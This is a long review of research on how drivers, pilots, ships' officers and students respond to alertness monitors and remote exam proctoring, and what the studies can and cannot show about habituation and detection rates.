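None of these results is strong by itself, and the researchers tested many measures, so one or two could easily be flukes. The eye measures and the steering improved together, which is more persuasive. The camera did not measure lane position, so drivers could not have improved it just by holding their eyes open. The drivers were probably a little more alert, but they also knew which trip had the feedback and may have tried harder on it.

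The feedback mainly helped the sleepiest drivers. Seven of the 16 had more than 40 alarms and alerts over the two trips (counting those the silent system would have given), and five of those seven had fewer with feedback. Only three of the other nine did. Three drivers never became drowsy enough to trigger anything.

Drivers stretched and shifted in their seats more when they had feedback, but nobody stopped to rest on either trip. Five took breaks for personal hygiene, none longer than three minutes. This is weak evidence of what warnings do on a real road, because the researchers had paid drivers to finish on time and banned naps and caffeine, so a driver who pulled over could only have sat there.

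Moving around probably helped only briefly. Drivers rated themselves less sleepy after the trip with feedback than after the trip without it, but the difference had disappeared by the time they finished a ten-minute reaction test. They also did no better on the test. A warning that leads a tired driver to rub his face and keep driving may lower his drowsiness score for a few minutes, but he still needs sleep.

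### Did the drivers anticipate the alarm?

In the abstract of their report, Mallis and colleagues write that drivers "anticipated the onset of the audible drowsiness alarm, from moment to moment", and roused themselves until the gauge fell. If so, the drivers had learned to prevent the alarm, much as German train drivers release their pedal before the lamp lights. But a detailed timing analysis in an appendix to the same report found no close link between the gauge and the drivers' movements.

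For that analysis, the researchers calculated how many times per minute each driver moved while the gauge was green. They multiplied this rate by the number of minutes the gauge was yellow or red to get the number of movements expected in that time if the driver ignored the gauge. A driver who was responding to the gauge should have moved more than expected.

In the second half of his trip with feedback, one driver moved 18 times during 21 yellow or red minutes, compared with about 23 times expected at his usual rate. On the trip without feedback, he moved 53 times in the 44 minutes when the gauge would have been yellow or red, compared with an expected 41. So he moved more than expected in his drowsy minutes only when he couldn't see the gauge. The other drivers showed no consistent sign of responding to the gauge either, although some had too few drowsy or alert minutes for a reliable estimate.

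Drivers instead moved more with feedback than without it throughout the trip. In the first half, the typical driver moved 0.46 times per minute while the gauge was green, compared with 0.32 without feedback. In the second half, the figures were 0.67 and 0.51.

This analysis is good evidence that drivers did not wait for a warning and then move, but weaker evidence that they did not move in anticipation of one. A driver who sat up as the green lights climbed, before they turned yellow, would have moved during a green minute, so the researchers would have counted that movement towards his usual rate. A better test would compare green minutes in which the score was rising with those in which it was falling. The researchers did plot every driver's movements against his one-minute score and saw little connection, which is also some evidence against anticipation.

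The claim in the abstract therefore has little support, though it could still be true. The report's summary and conclusions make the more modest claim that the feedback made drivers generally more active. Several drivers said that it prompted them to concentrate. This looks more like reactivity than adaptation without intent, since they knew about the monitor and were trying to stay awake. Each driver made only one trip with feedback, so the experiment could not show whether the effect would last, and Mallis and colleagues acknowledged that novelty might explain some of it.

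### Months with a camera in the cab

*The Drowsy Driver Warning System Field Operational Test* (Hanowski, Blanco and colleagues, 2008) describes a later, much larger trial on real roads. The researchers fitted 46 trucks with a newer PERCLOS camera and randomly assigned 103 drivers, 79 to receive warnings and 24 to a control group. *Assessment of a Drowsy Driver Warning System for Heavy-Vehicle Drivers* (Blanco, Bocanegra and colleagues, 2009) reports the results, with a safety analysis based on 96 of the drivers. The cameras first ran silently for an average of 39 days. The test group then drove with warnings on for an average of 63 days, while the control group's cameras stayed silent. This was long enough for habits to form, given that the Tesla drivers had changed how they answered steering reminders within four weeks.

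The camera was poor at detecting drowsiness. It didn't work in daylight or with glasses, so the researchers analysed only stretches of at least half an hour in the dark at 35 mph or more. They checked 15,386 alerts from these stretches against video, including those the system had logged without sounding. Only 721 (4.7%) followed slow closing of the eyes. In many of the others, the driver had glanced at a mirror or looked down at a logbook, and the camera had registered the eyes as closed. The reviewers confirmed no alerts for 31 of the 90 drivers who had any.

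The reviewers probably missed some valid alerts. A quality check found that about 2% of the alerts they rejected were valid, but counting those would raise the valid share of all alerts to only between 6% and 7%.

When the warnings came on, the test group's average PERCLOS, as measured by the camera, fell by 1.44 percentage points (*p* = 0.008). But researchers also scored PERCLOS by hand, from 1,433 video clips taken at random times. By that measure, the test group's score fell by only 0.47 points, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.39). In 294 clips that the researchers could score both ways, the two measures had a correlation of just 0.09, so the camera was hardly measuring how much the drivers' eyes were closed.

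One possible explanation is that the warnings taught drivers to look away from the road ahead less often. Suppose an alert sounds whenever a driver spends a while checking the mirrors, and stops when he faces forward again. This is negative reinforcement, like the horn in a train cab, and over time it might lead him to check his mirrors less without deciding to. The camera's score would fall even though his eyelids drooped as much as before. Checking the mirrors less would also be dangerous, since a truck driver needs to know what is alongside him.

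This is speculation, because nobody counted mirror checks before and after the warnings came on. Blanco and colleagues found no significant effect of the number of days in the study on either measure, whereas gradual learning should have kept lowering the camera's score. Drivers could still have learned within the first few days and then stopped changing. There are also more ordinary explanations. The two measures covered different conditions, because the hand-scored clips included daytime driving and the camera's figures did not. And once the warnings were on, the difference between the test and control groups was not significant even by the camera's measure (*p* = 0.17).

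The number of confirmed alerts doesn't show whether drowsiness fell either. The test group had no fewer of them per week after the warnings were turned on. But the system had run at its least sensitive setting while it was silent, and drivers could change the setting once the warnings were active. Most of the confirmed alerts then came at the medium setting, so the greater sensitivity could have hidden a real fall in drowsiness.

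The trial gives clearer evidence of what drivers did after a confirmed alert. Test-group drivers took an average of 59 minutes to stop for at least ten minutes during the silent phase, and 66 minutes when the warnings were audible. This increase was the opposite of the intended effect, though it fell just short of statistical significance. Unlike the men in the simulator, these drivers were free to nap or drink coffee, but they had deliveries to make, and a tired driver can't always find a safe place to park a truck. In surveys, drivers said they often responded to a warning by talking on the phone or rolling down a window.

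The warnings also had no measurable effect on how much drivers slept or how often they crashed or nearly crashed. Blanco and colleagues nevertheless write in the abstract that the test group was less drowsy and that the device improved safety overall. In the executive summary, they call its effect on driver performance inconclusive, which fits the data better. Drivers who liked the device tended to get a higher proportion of valid alerts, so a more accurate camera might well have done more good.

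These cameras date from the early 2000s, and today's are much better at telling a turned head from a closed eye. But Dunn and colleagues found in 2026 that the problem persisted with their railway cab camera.

### Looking at a hazard and still hitting it

Even a camera that tracked a driver's gaze perfectly could not measure what the driver expected to happen next. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, a test-track study by Victor and colleagues, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit an obstacle with their eyes on it and their hands on the wheel. Given the sample size, the true rate under those conditions could plausibly be between 19% and 39%.

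The researchers had explicitly told drivers about the system's limits and their responsibility to supervise it, but this did not prevent the crashes. To avoid the obstacle, a driver had to look at it, recognise it as something the car might hit, and realise that the car would not brake or steer around it. A gaze monitor checks only whether the driver looked. Victor and colleagues concluded that designers should either build automation that doesn't rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver has to act.

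The driving-simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* found a similar gap between seeing a hazard and acting on it. Drivers using partial automation were not clearly slower to look at hazards than manual drivers, with one exception that the researchers suspected was a statistical fluke. But they braked or steered significantly later, and were closer to a collision when they did. Most manual drivers acted before they had to. Part of the delay with automation may have been physical, since drivers with their hands off the wheel need time to take hold of it. A camera that recorded only gaze would have shown little difference between the two groups.

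Neither study shows that people adapt to gaze monitoring. The test-track crashes happened in a staged conflict after a short drive, so we can't use their rate to estimate how often such crashes happen on ordinary roads or whether the problem gets worse over months. But the results show a limit to what a better gaze-based proxy for attention can achieve.

An agreed test of whether a driver is ready to act would give carmakers something to check their monitors against. *From Mackworth's clock to the open road* (Cabrall, Happee and de Winter, 2016) shows that researchers were far from having one. It reviews 69 tasks from 39 publications on drivers' vigilance and compares them with Mackworth's and other classic laboratory vigilance tests on 18 features of those tests. On average, tasks that were part of driving itself clearly shared only 36% of the features, while tasks added on top of driving,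 such as responding to an unrelated signal, shared 64%.

Only 59% of the driving tasks specified a signal for the driver to detect, and signal frequency was reported for only 21%. Without that information, researchers can't calculate what share of the important events a driver noticed. A real road has no fixed list of important events, so driving is much harder to score than watching a radar screen. Eye position is easier to measure, which is part of its appeal as a proxy for attention.

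### What regulators and rating programmes test

The European Union requires two kinds of attention warning in new cars. A drowsiness warning has been compulsory in all new cars since July 2024. It has to respond by the time a driver reaches level 8 on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, a nine-point scale on which 8 means sleepy and making some effort to stay awake. Carmakers can infer drowsiness from steering instead of using a camera.

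The EU's distraction warning, which in practice needs a camera, became compulsory for new models in July 2024 and for all new cars in July 2026. The car must warn a driver who looks down, for example towards their lap, for more than 6 seconds at 20 to 50 km/h, or for more than 3.5 seconds at higher speeds. At 100 km/h, a car travels almost 100 metres in 3.5 seconds.

A limit on the length of a single glance can miss a driver who repeatedly looks down for slightly less than the limit. Someone who keeps looking down for three seconds and up for one watches the road for only a quarter of the time, but never reaches the limit. Drivers could drift into such a pattern without meaning to, because the warning would interrupt only their longest glances.

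Euro NCAP, which gives new cars safety ratings in Europe, covers part of this gap. Since 2023 it has awarded points to cars that detect repeated short glances as well as long ones. A driver counts as distracted after looking away from the road for a total of 10 seconds within 30 seconds. The driver in the example would reach that total in about 13 seconds. Adding up glances makes it harder to avoid detection by looking up briefly, though a driver who looks up without taking anything in will still go undetected.

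In the United States, IIHS began rating the safeguards on partial automation in 2024. To earn the top rating, a system has to monitor both where drivers are looking and whether their hands are ready to steer, and has to escalate quickly if they don't respond. IIHS rated one of the first 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. Checking both gaze and hands helps because each check catches lapses that the other misses, though the drivers who crashed on the test track would have passed both. A camera can detect that someone holding the wheel is looking at a phone, and a check on the hands can catch a driver who is watching the road but isn't ready to take over.

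These programmes test whether a car detects a certain behaviour and how soon it warns the driver, usually in a short trial where someone looks away or closes their eyes. None of them follows ordinary drivers for weeks to see whether the warnings make them more attentive or only change the timing of their glances. A monitor could therefore get full marks and still become less useful over months of ownership as drivers adapt to it.

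Researchers could test a gaze monitor for such changes with a month-long loan like the one IIHS arranged with the Teslas. They would need to sample where drivers looked throughout each trip, not only around warnings, and occasionally check whether drivers had noticed what was in front of them, for example by measuring how early they slowed down for a hazard. Some of the cars should record gaze but never give warnings. If attention fell equally in both groups, the warnings would not be the cause.

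## Alertness devices for pilots and ships' officers

An airliner or a ship can usually travel safely for many minutes with nobody touching the controls. Alertness devices for pilots and ships' officers therefore allow minutes to pass before warning them, whereas a car's gaze monitor allows only seconds. Recordings from real flights show that pilots can doze without setting off such a device. Evidence that pilots or officers adapt to the devices over time is weak and rests mainly on analogy with railways.

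### Timing how long a pilot does nothing

A cockpit activity monitor works much like an American locomotive alerter, except that it doesn't apply any brakes. On Boeing's version, a timer restarts whenever a pilot uses certain controls, including the autopilot panel, the flight computer's keypad and the radio's transmit switch. If it runs out, the message "PILOT RESPONSE" appears on the crew's alert display. According to *Report on pilot incapacitation management* (Rutten, Roelen and colleagues, 2024), the system suppresses the message below 20,000 feet, during a climb and when the flaps are out.

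Airbus tested a similar device, the Electronic Pilot Activity Monitor, on transatlantic flights before 2001. Speyer (2024), who took part in the work, describes it in *Point sur les détecteurs d'hypovigilance et d'incapacité des pilotes de lignes*. Pilots could set the timer to between 2 and 45 minutes, and a strip of five lights showed how much time was left. When the time ran out, a visual warning came on, and an alarm sounded if another minute passed without a response.

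A train is fairly safe once its vigilance device has stopped it, but an airliner has to keep flying, so the alarm is useful only if it wakes somebody. One exception is a system Garmin sells for small aircraft with one pilot, which can divert to the nearest airport and land if the pilot stops using the controls.

Airbus tested its monitor on the Belgian airline Sabena's flights between Brussels and New York, which left in the evening and returned overnight. Connecting the device to the aircraft's systems would have required certifying it, so an Airbus observer sat in the cockpit and restarted the timer by hand whenever a pilot touched one of the relevant controls. Electrodes recorded the pilots' brain waves, eye movements and heartbeat. Rutten and colleagues report a sample of 28 pilots on 28 flights.

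The pilots' microsleeps did not reliably coincide with inactivity. In one recording, a pilot had several microsleeps without setting off the alarm because he was still using the controls. Two later microsleeps would have coincided with an alarm only if the pilots had chosen the ten-minute setting. Pilots also touched the controls less when their brain waves suggested monotony but not necessarily sleepiness, so a shorter timer would have sounded more often for pilots who were awake with nothing to do.

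Speyer concluded that activity alone could not predict a loss of vigilance. He also warned that any action would restart the timer, even one unrelated to the pilot's task, and that this could lead to automatic behaviour. He compared this to the dead man's pedal on French trains. The worry is reasonable, but the Sabena flights did not test it. If both pilots on each flight took part, each pilot used the device on about two flights, which is very little time to form a habit.

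Airbus then tracked pilots' eyelids with four infrared cameras, two for each pilot, and software sorted each pilot's state into green, orange or red. Long eye closures matched the slow brain waves of light sleep fairly well, with a correlation of 85% according to Speyer. But the software crashed regularly and missed many useful episodes. The company that made it and Sabena both went out of business in 2001, and the work moved to the ground.

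### How often pilots doze

In the 1990s Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) paid for two studies of sleep on Boeing 747s, on flights of about nine hours with three-person crews. In the first, between London and Miami, the 12 pilots were free to sleep, and ten either slept or showed signs of sleepiness in their brain waves and eye movements. In the second, between London and Chicago, researchers asked the pilots to stay awake unless safety required a nap. Most still became sleepy or fell asleep at night, according to the CAA's *Wakefulness on the Civil Flight Deck* (2003).

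Most spells of sleepiness lasted less than 20 seconds. A pilot could easily fail to notice one, so surveys probably miss many of them.

The French researchers Cabon, Coblentz and colleagues (1993) took physiological measurements from train drivers and long-haul flight crews in *Human Vigilance in Railway and long-haul flight operation*. Recordings from 156 airline flights later showed frequent drops in alertness, mostly during the monotonous cruise but also during the descent. These drops often occurred in both pilots at the same time. A second pilot is the main safeguard against the first falling asleep, but two people on the same flight get tired for the same reasons.

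Pilots report a good deal of dozing. Rutten and colleagues surveyed 6,300 European pilots in late 2023, and 3,369 said they had noticed a colleague with closed eyes when judging whether that person was fit to fly. Airlines and pilots' unions distributed the survey, so pilots worried about fatigue may have been more likely to answer. The figure also covers whole careers and does not show how often pilots fall asleep on a given flight.

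The CAA's researchers had looked for something an alarm could measure. Control inputs were no use because even pilots who were awake went long periods without making any. Eye movements were the most sensitive measure, but nobody could record them unobtrusively in a working cockpit. The researchers settled on wrist movement as a compromise. Pilots who were awake rarely kept a wrist still for more than a minute, so five minutes of stillness suggested sleep.

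### A wrist alarm on night flights

The resulting device looked like a watch and contained a motion sensor. After five minutes without movement, it sounded an alarm, measured at 95 decibels from 30 centimetres away, until the pilot pressed a button. The CAA tested it on 21 Air New Zealand pilots flying from Auckland to Perth by day and back overnight, using electrodes to determine when they were actually asleep.

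In about 200 hours of use, the alarm sounded 22 times. Eleven of these were tests or demonstrations. Of the other 11, eight followed sleep or clear sleepiness, two followed weaker signs of reduced alertness, and one went to a pilot who was sitting still but fully awake. The drowsiness cameras in American trucks did much worse, with fewer than one alert in ten valid. However, the eight clearest successes seem to have come from only two pilots.

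The same two pilots also show how the device failed. One slept for a total of 33 minutes, with interruptions, and the alarm sounded only three times. A sleeper who kept still would have set it off roughly every five minutes, but he stirred now and then, and each movement restarted the timer. When the alarm sounded, it woke him for up to a minute, and then he went back to sleep. Eventually he switched it off. The other pilot slept for eight and a half minutes before an alarm, woke for about 45 seconds, and slept for another five minutes.

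In one small trial, the alarm worked, restarted without anyone's attention, and was off when it might have helped. Only the restarts resemble adaptation, and they probably weren't learned, because people naturally stir in their sleep, especially in a seat, and these pilots had worn the device for only one return trip. The German train drivers, by contrast, developed their pedal rhythm with practice.

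The CAA recommended that the timer ignore up to a minute of movement if long periods of stillness came before and after it. That would catch more sleeping pilots, though it might produce more false alarms for pilots who sit quietly. The CAA concluded that the device would improve safety by preventing unintended sleep. The device could clearly wake people, but the trial can't show how much sleep it prevented because the pilots did not fly the same route without it.

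Two of the three pilots who slept properly on the night flight knew they had, and one of the two had planned a nap. The trial therefore provides little evidence that people pass such a check without knowing they are asleep, although three pilots are far too few to settle the question.

### Watch alarms on a ship's bridge

An officer alone on a ship's bridge at night has much the same problem as a pilot in the cruise. International rules require most large merchant ships to carry a watch alarm. Under the International Maritime Organization's standard, the crew sets a timer to between 3 and 12 minutes. If the officer doesn't reset it in that time, a light flashes, and 15 seconds later an alarm sounds on the bridge. After another 15 seconds, an alarm sounds where the captain or a backup officer can hear it. If nobody responds, the alarm then sounds for other crew members.

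With the longest setting, an officer could therefore be asleep for up to twelve and a half minutes before anyone else heard an alarm. At 12 knots, the ship would travel about 4.6 kilometres in that time. Still, alerting a second person is likely to help more than sounding a louder alarm beside the sleeping officer.

Officers usually reset the timer with a button. The standard allows buttons only in places with a proper view for keeping a lookout, and holding one down does not extend the interval. An officer could still learn to press the button automatically, as train drivers do. Some ships also have motion sensors that restart the timer whenever somebody moves on the bridge, which spares a busy officer from pressing buttons. The sensors require no particular action that could become automatic, but a sleeping officer who shifts in a chair might restart the timer, as the Air New Zealand pilots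 did with their wrists.

In March 2013 the cargo ship *Danio* ran aground off the Farne Islands, on the English coast, after the officer on watch fell asleep alone on the bridge. British investigators found that nobody had switched on the watch alarm, which might well have woken the officer or called the captain. The accident is a good argument for making alarms start automatically, but it can't show whether officers adapt to a running alarm.

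### What the railway evidence can and can't show

Rutten and colleagues suggest that designers might consider a dead man's switch for a pilot flying alone, and that they should first carefully analyse the risk of automatic responses. Their evidence for that risk comes from trains. They cite research on automatic behaviour in drivers, and the 2003 accident at Waterfall in Australia, where a foot pedal stayed down although the driver was incapacitated. (Waterfall is an example of a passive control failing, and involved no learned response.)

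The comparison with train drivers is partly apt, because a pilot or ship's officer who has to press a button at intervals would be learning much the same action.

Pilots would build up practice much more slowly than train drivers. A German train driver may release the pedal 240 times an hour. A pilot with a ten-minute timer would need to press a button at most about six times an hour, and would take about 40 hours to get as much practice as the driver gets in one. If ordinary use of the controls also restarted the timer, the pilot would press the button even less often. So although longer intervals leave more time for undetected sleep, they may also delay the habit of responding automatically.

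None of the trials of these devices followed the same people for months, so they can't show whether people learn to respond while drowsy. A suitable study would record a pilot's brain waves or eye closure on the first flights with a device and again after a year, and count how often the pilot responded while drowsy.

### One pilot at the controls

The question has become more pressing because aircraft manufacturers want to fly long routes with fewer pilots. In what the industry calls extended minimum-crew operations, both pilots would be in the cockpit for take-off and landing, but one would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept. Pilots on two-person crews may already nap in their seats for up to 45 minutes, but the new rest periods would last two to two and a half hours.

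The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on whether having one pilot fly while the other sleeps could be as safe as having both awake. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate that it was. The main obstacles included detecting when the pilot at the controls has fallen asleep or become incapacitated, the grogginess of the pilot who has to wake up and take over, and the loss of a colleague to catch mistakes.

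The researchers compared technology with a human colleague. In a 1971 experiment, pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes, with an average of 90 seconds, to notice that the person beside them was subtly incapacitated. A colleague can spot sweating, closed eyes or a strange decision, and can ask what is wrong. The researchers found no single instrument that covers every type of incapacitation, and judged the available sensors slower and less accurate than a co-pilot. *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about sensors for physical and mental incapacitation.

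Rutten and colleagues argue that, under the rules for certifying large aircraft, a monitor should fail to detect incapacitation no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. Sudden and complete incapacitation is so rare that a monitor could miss every case and stay within this limit. Even for pilots aged 55 to 64, the researchers' upper estimate is about once in a million hours. Sleep is far more common, and they think a monitor should detect severe fatigue too. If a lone pilot dozed off once in every 100 hours, the monitor could miss only one episode in 1,000.

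Lone pilots may well doze more often than that. In a simulator experiment for the project, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the period with one pilot at the controls. Several pilots thought they had experienced microsleeps, and those flying alone said they were bored.

An activity monitor would work poorly in the cruise because the pilot has so little to do. Rutten and colleagues therefore suggested that the aircraft might have to prompt the pilot for a response, as a train does. They also considered sending a member of the cabin crew into the cockpit, for example every 15 minutes, perhaps with a list of questions. They doubted that the questions would remain effective if they were the same each time. They did not test this, but it is a sensible prediction, since a tired pilot could learn to give familiar answers with little thought. Cargo flights often have no cabin crew to make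 such checks.

The conclusion covers what researchers could demonstrate in 2025 and leaves open whether a future cockpit could do better. Manufacturers had told the researchers that their aircraft would monitor the pilot, but gave no details. The international federation of airline pilots' associations (IFALPA), whose members' jobs and lives are both at stake, cites the report in a paper for the United Nations' aviation body and doubts that anyone could ever manage the risks acceptably.

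EASA accepted the findings and said that reduced crews would need new cockpit technology and more research. In June 2025, *AIN*, an aviation magazine, called this a pause in the agency's research on single-pilot flying. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) lists 12 new rulemaking tasks, none of them about reduced crews. The agency expected to finish a full revision of the plan towards the end of 2026, to apply from 2027. The EU is still funding a project, led by the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, to help an aircraft land safely if its pilot is incapacitated, but the project aims only for a design at the second of nine stages of technological readiness.

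EASA now wants such technology to be proven first in two-pilot cockpits. That would be a good opportunity to study how pilots adapt, because a device could run for years with a second pilot present to notice if it failed. But researchers would need a record of the warnings and how pilots responded to them. IFALPA's *Fatigue Measuring Equipment and Pilot Activity Monitoring* opposes keeping any record of warnings from activity monitors, and accepts fatigue-measuring equipment only for scientific studies or fatigue-management programmes that the pilots' association has agreed to.

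## Students under remote exam proctoring

Students taking a proctored exam at home mostly have to avoid doing things, unlike drivers and pilots, who have to do something to satisfy an alertness device. Proctoring software treats some movements and sounds as possible signs of cheating. In September 2020, a lecturer in North Carolina told a class that one student had made 776 head and eye movements in six minutes, a count that came from the software, according to The Washington Post's *Cheating-detection companies made millions during the pandemic. Now students are fighting back* (2020). That is about two movements a second, and people's eyes normally move more often than that when they read.

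### From recordings to flags

*Examining the Examiners* (Balash, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 102 people in the United States who had taken proctored exams. The survey ran in late 2020, when the pandemic had moved many exams online. The most common proctoring methods were a browser that blocks other websites (70% of students), webcam recording (64%), screen recording (60%), a live proctor (60%) and microphone recording (50%).

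Proctorio, a widely used program, analyses recordings automatically. It detects head and eye movements, a missing or extra face, noise, and computer activity such as copying text or leaving the exam page. The teacher can decide how much each of these counts (Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues, 2021, *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*). The program combines them into a suspicion score from 0 to 100. By default, a score up to 35 is low and one of 60 or more is high. The program also counts abnormalities, which are differences between a student's behaviour and the class average.

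Because the program compares students with their classmates, if most of a class sits unusually still to avoid suspicion, a student who moves a normal amount will stand out more and could look guilty. This is only an inference from how the program works.

A high suspicion score does not settle whether a student cheated. At HU, a Dutch university of applied sciences, reviewers check the recordings after the exam, but only at the moments the software marked, according to HU's *F.A.Q*. At the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences, reviewers report possible fraud to an examination board, which investigates and decides (*Online Proctoring*). Some other systems interrupt the exam to warn the student, or make the student correct the behaviour before continuing. But *Work in progress side facing cameras and remote proctoring integrity* notes that companies keep the exact rules secret. Students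 also can't see their Proctorio suspicion score.

### What honest students change

Many students fear being wrongly flagged for cheating. *Out of my control* (Pokorny, Ballen and colleagues, 2023) surveyed students on 11 biology courses at three American universities. Of the 264 who rated all ten concerns on a list, 68% were very concerned that the software would wrongly flag them, and 53% that their professor would. Accusations seem much rarer than the fear of them, since only two of the 102 people in the survey by Balash and colleagues said proctoring software had accused them.

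Two other studies asked people about their experience of being monitored. In *I didn't even want to turn my head*, Chaudhry, Mann and colleagues (2022) interviewed 14 students at Carleton University in Canada. In *Re-Examining the Examiners*, Hutchinson, Ly and colleagues (2026) repeated the 2020 survey in 2024 with 127 people who had taken a proctored exam, most of whom were no longer students.

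| Change | Evidence | Deliberate? |
|---|---|---|
| Looking away less | A nursing student told The Washington Post that she had not wanted to move her eyes too much | Yes |
| Sitting still | Students told Chaudhry and colleagues that they limited their movements; one did not turn her head when her autistic brother tapped her on the shoulder | Yes |
| Staying in view | One person told Hutchinson and colleagues that keeping their face on camera and not looking suspicious took up most of their attention | Yes |
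| Finishing early | One student told Pokorny and colleagues that they usually finished as soon as possible to escape having to think about every movement | Yes |
| Reading silently | Students told The Washington Post that the software had flagged them for reading questions aloud, but did not say they had stopped | Only inferred |

These accounts show that some honest students restrict themselves, but not how many do. In the 2020 survey, 12% said monitoring had distracted them or caused enough stress to hurt their performance. Another 18% described it as positive, and one student in this group said it had kept them focused on the test.

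Little evidence suggests that any of these changes becomes a habit. Madison Tracy, a student at Ohio State University, had taken 18 exams with Proctorio when she spoke to The Washington Post. She still had to remind herself before each one not to stretch or look away, as she normally would to refocus, so the restraint had not become automatic. But she is one student, and people can't report changes they haven't noticed. To find those, researchers would have to compare students' recorded movements in their first proctored exam and their tenth.

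In Woldeab and Brothen (2026), *Students' Experiences with Online Proctoring*, 74% of one group of psychology students and 85% of another had taken more than two proctored exams outside the course.

People also seem to be getting more comfortable with proctoring. The share who considered it a reasonable trade-off between privacy and exam integrity rose from 41% in the 2020 survey to more than 70% in the 2024 one. The two surveys asked different people, but *Exploring the Impact* (Woldeab and Brothen, 2024) followed the same 321 students through four exams and found that they rated the system as increasingly fair. Neither result shows whether students' behaviour changed. Those who feel comfortable may have stopped restricting their movements, or may still restrict them but no longer notice.

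### Anxiety and exam scores

Students who watch their own movements have less attention for the exam, which might lower their scores. Woldeab and Brothen (2021), in *Video Surveillance of Online Exam Proctoring*, looked for this effect in 237 students on an online course that used Proctorio. Students who were more anxious about proctored exams scored slightly lower. The correlations were between −0.15 and −0.24, so anxiety accounted for at most about 6% of the variation in scores. Worry about false flags had no relationship with scores.

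The researchers doubted that proctoring caused even the small effect of anxiety. After they controlled for students' general test anxiety, the correlation with final-exam scores shrank to −0.07, which could easily be chance. Anxiety also added nothing to a model that predicted those scores from earlier exams, coursework, practice and academic ability.

That model is weaker evidence than it looks, because Proctorio had monitored the earlier exams too. If anxiety about the camera lowered a student's score by five points on every exam, the earlier scores would already reflect the loss, and adding anxiety to the model would not improve its predictions. Participants were also stronger students than nonparticipants, averaging 218 out of 255 points in the course compared with 194. Since everyone took the exams under proctoring, the study can't show how they would have done without it.

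### Scores with and without proctoring

Bergmans and colleagues summarise several comparisons of proctored and unproctored exams on the same material. Among 147 students on a medical terminology course, those without proctoring scored 14% higher and spent twice as long on the tests. In an experiment by Hylton and colleagues, students without proctoring took 30% longer and scored 3% higher, though the difference in scores was not statistically significant.

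A gap like this has two possible causes:

- score gap = points that proctoring stops students gaining by cheating + points that honest work loses to strain

If the average score falls from 80 to 70 with proctoring, the drop may be entirely due to prevented cheating. The same drop could also combine 4 points' worth of prevented cheating with 6 points lost to stress and distraction. The extra time students take without proctoring is just as ambiguous. They may be looking up answers or thinking calmly, and at least one proctored student hurried to get away from the camera.

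Dendir and Maxwell (2020) found in *Cheating in online courses* that scores in two online courses fell by 10 to 20% after the university introduced webcam proctoring. Students' characteristics also predicted their scores better than before. This is consistent with less cheating, because cheating lets students score well whatever their ability. Strain from being monitored could also explain the result if it mainly hurt weaker students, but not if it lowered everyone's scores equally.

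Researchers can separate the effects of strain and reduced cheating by using two tests, one with answers that people can look up and one without. Strain should lower scores on both, whereas less cheating should lower scores only on the first. Karim and colleagues used this method with 295 people, randomly assigning them to remote proctoring or none. They found no direct effect of proctoring on performance and thought it might reduce cheating. However, 30% of the proctored group withdrew, compared with 19% of the others. If the people who found the camera most stressful were among those who left, the remaining scores would understate the strain.

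Weiner and Hurtz compared remote proctoring with supervised exam rooms, which should also discourage cheating, and found very similar scores among more than 14,000 people. This suggests that a webcam adds little strain for the average person beyond that of an ordinary exam, though a serious effect on a small minority would barely change the average score.

Unsupervised exams may have produced less cheating than many lecturers feared. When Iowa State University moved online in spring 2020, students' scores on unsupervised exams were slightly higher than their earlier supervised scores but consistent with them, according to SciTechDaily's *Defying expectations researchers find little evidence of cheating with online unsupervised exams*. Those exams took place before students could ask an AI chatbot for the answers, so the result may not hold today.

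### The University of Twente's test of Proctorio

To find out how much cheating the software detects, researchers need to know who cheated. At the University of Twente in the Netherlands, Bergmans and colleagues paid 30 computer science students to take a specially written test with Proctorio. They asked six to cheat, five to act nervously and the other 19 to behave as they would in a real exam.

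On the default settings, nobody's score reached the high level, so the software raised no serious alarms about either cheaters or honest students. One of the six cheaters scored 13, among the lowest in the group, while the highest score, 51, belonged to an honest student. Honest students still received minor flags for things like background noise and looking down at a question on paper.

Staff then reviewed the recordings without knowing who had cheated. They caught one of the six cheaters and wrongly suspected one of the 24 honest students. The reviewers found full recordings so boring that they switched to clicking on the moments the software had highlighted. They were therefore likely to miss anything the software had missed.

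The researchers knew who the cheaters were and looked for settings that would place each of them in the top fifth of scores, the group that another Dutch university recommends checking by hand. They found such settings for only three of the six.

Six cheaters are too few for a precise estimate of the detection rate. Software that normally catches up to 46% of such students could plausibly miss all six. The students were also unusually skilled with computers, could plan together and risked nothing if caught, so ordinary students might be easier to detect. A Proctorio spokesperson referred Motherboard, a technology news outlet, to three other studies with larger samples.

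### Deterrence without much detection

Most of the students in the Twente test thought proctoring would prevent cheating, even though it had detected little of it. Bergmans and colleagues compare proctoring to a placebo, which helps because people believe in it.

Such a placebo could still prevent a lot of cheating. If 120 of 1,000 students would cheat unwatched and proctoring deterred half of them, 60 would still cheat. Reviewers as accurate as those at Twente would catch about 10 of those 60, so deterrence would stop six times as many cheaters as detection caught. The reviewers would also wrongly suspect about 39 of the 940 honest students, so roughly four in five of their suspects would be innocent. This is only an illustration, because each of the Twente rates depends on a single student, but it shows why an examination board should investigate before punishing anyone.

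Students' answers offer some evidence that proctoring deters cheating. In the 2020 survey, 63% said that proctoring made them less likely to cheat, though 60% thought they could still cheat. People may give the respectable answer, but Hutchinson and colleagues found no significant change in either belief four years later. If deterrence were wearing off as students learned how little the software catches, fewer should have said it made them less likely to cheat.

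Live proctors may detect more cheating. ProctorU, a company that employs them, told The Washington Post that it had confirmed rule violations in about 6% of 3.9 million exams. The company has an interest in showing that its service works, and the figure doesn't include cheaters the proctors missed.

### Conscious adaptation by people who were already complying

Honest students mostly restrain themselves deliberately, in reaction to being monitored. They may stay conscious of doing so partly because they get so little feedback. A train driver who presses the button in the cab silences the horn at once, but a student who looks away from the screen usually hears nothing, then or later, and has to guess what the software will count against them. None of the students Chaudhry and colleagues interviewed said they had read the software's documentation. Systems that interrupt the exam with a warning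 give immediate feedback, as the horn does, and could perhaps train students to sit still without their intending to.

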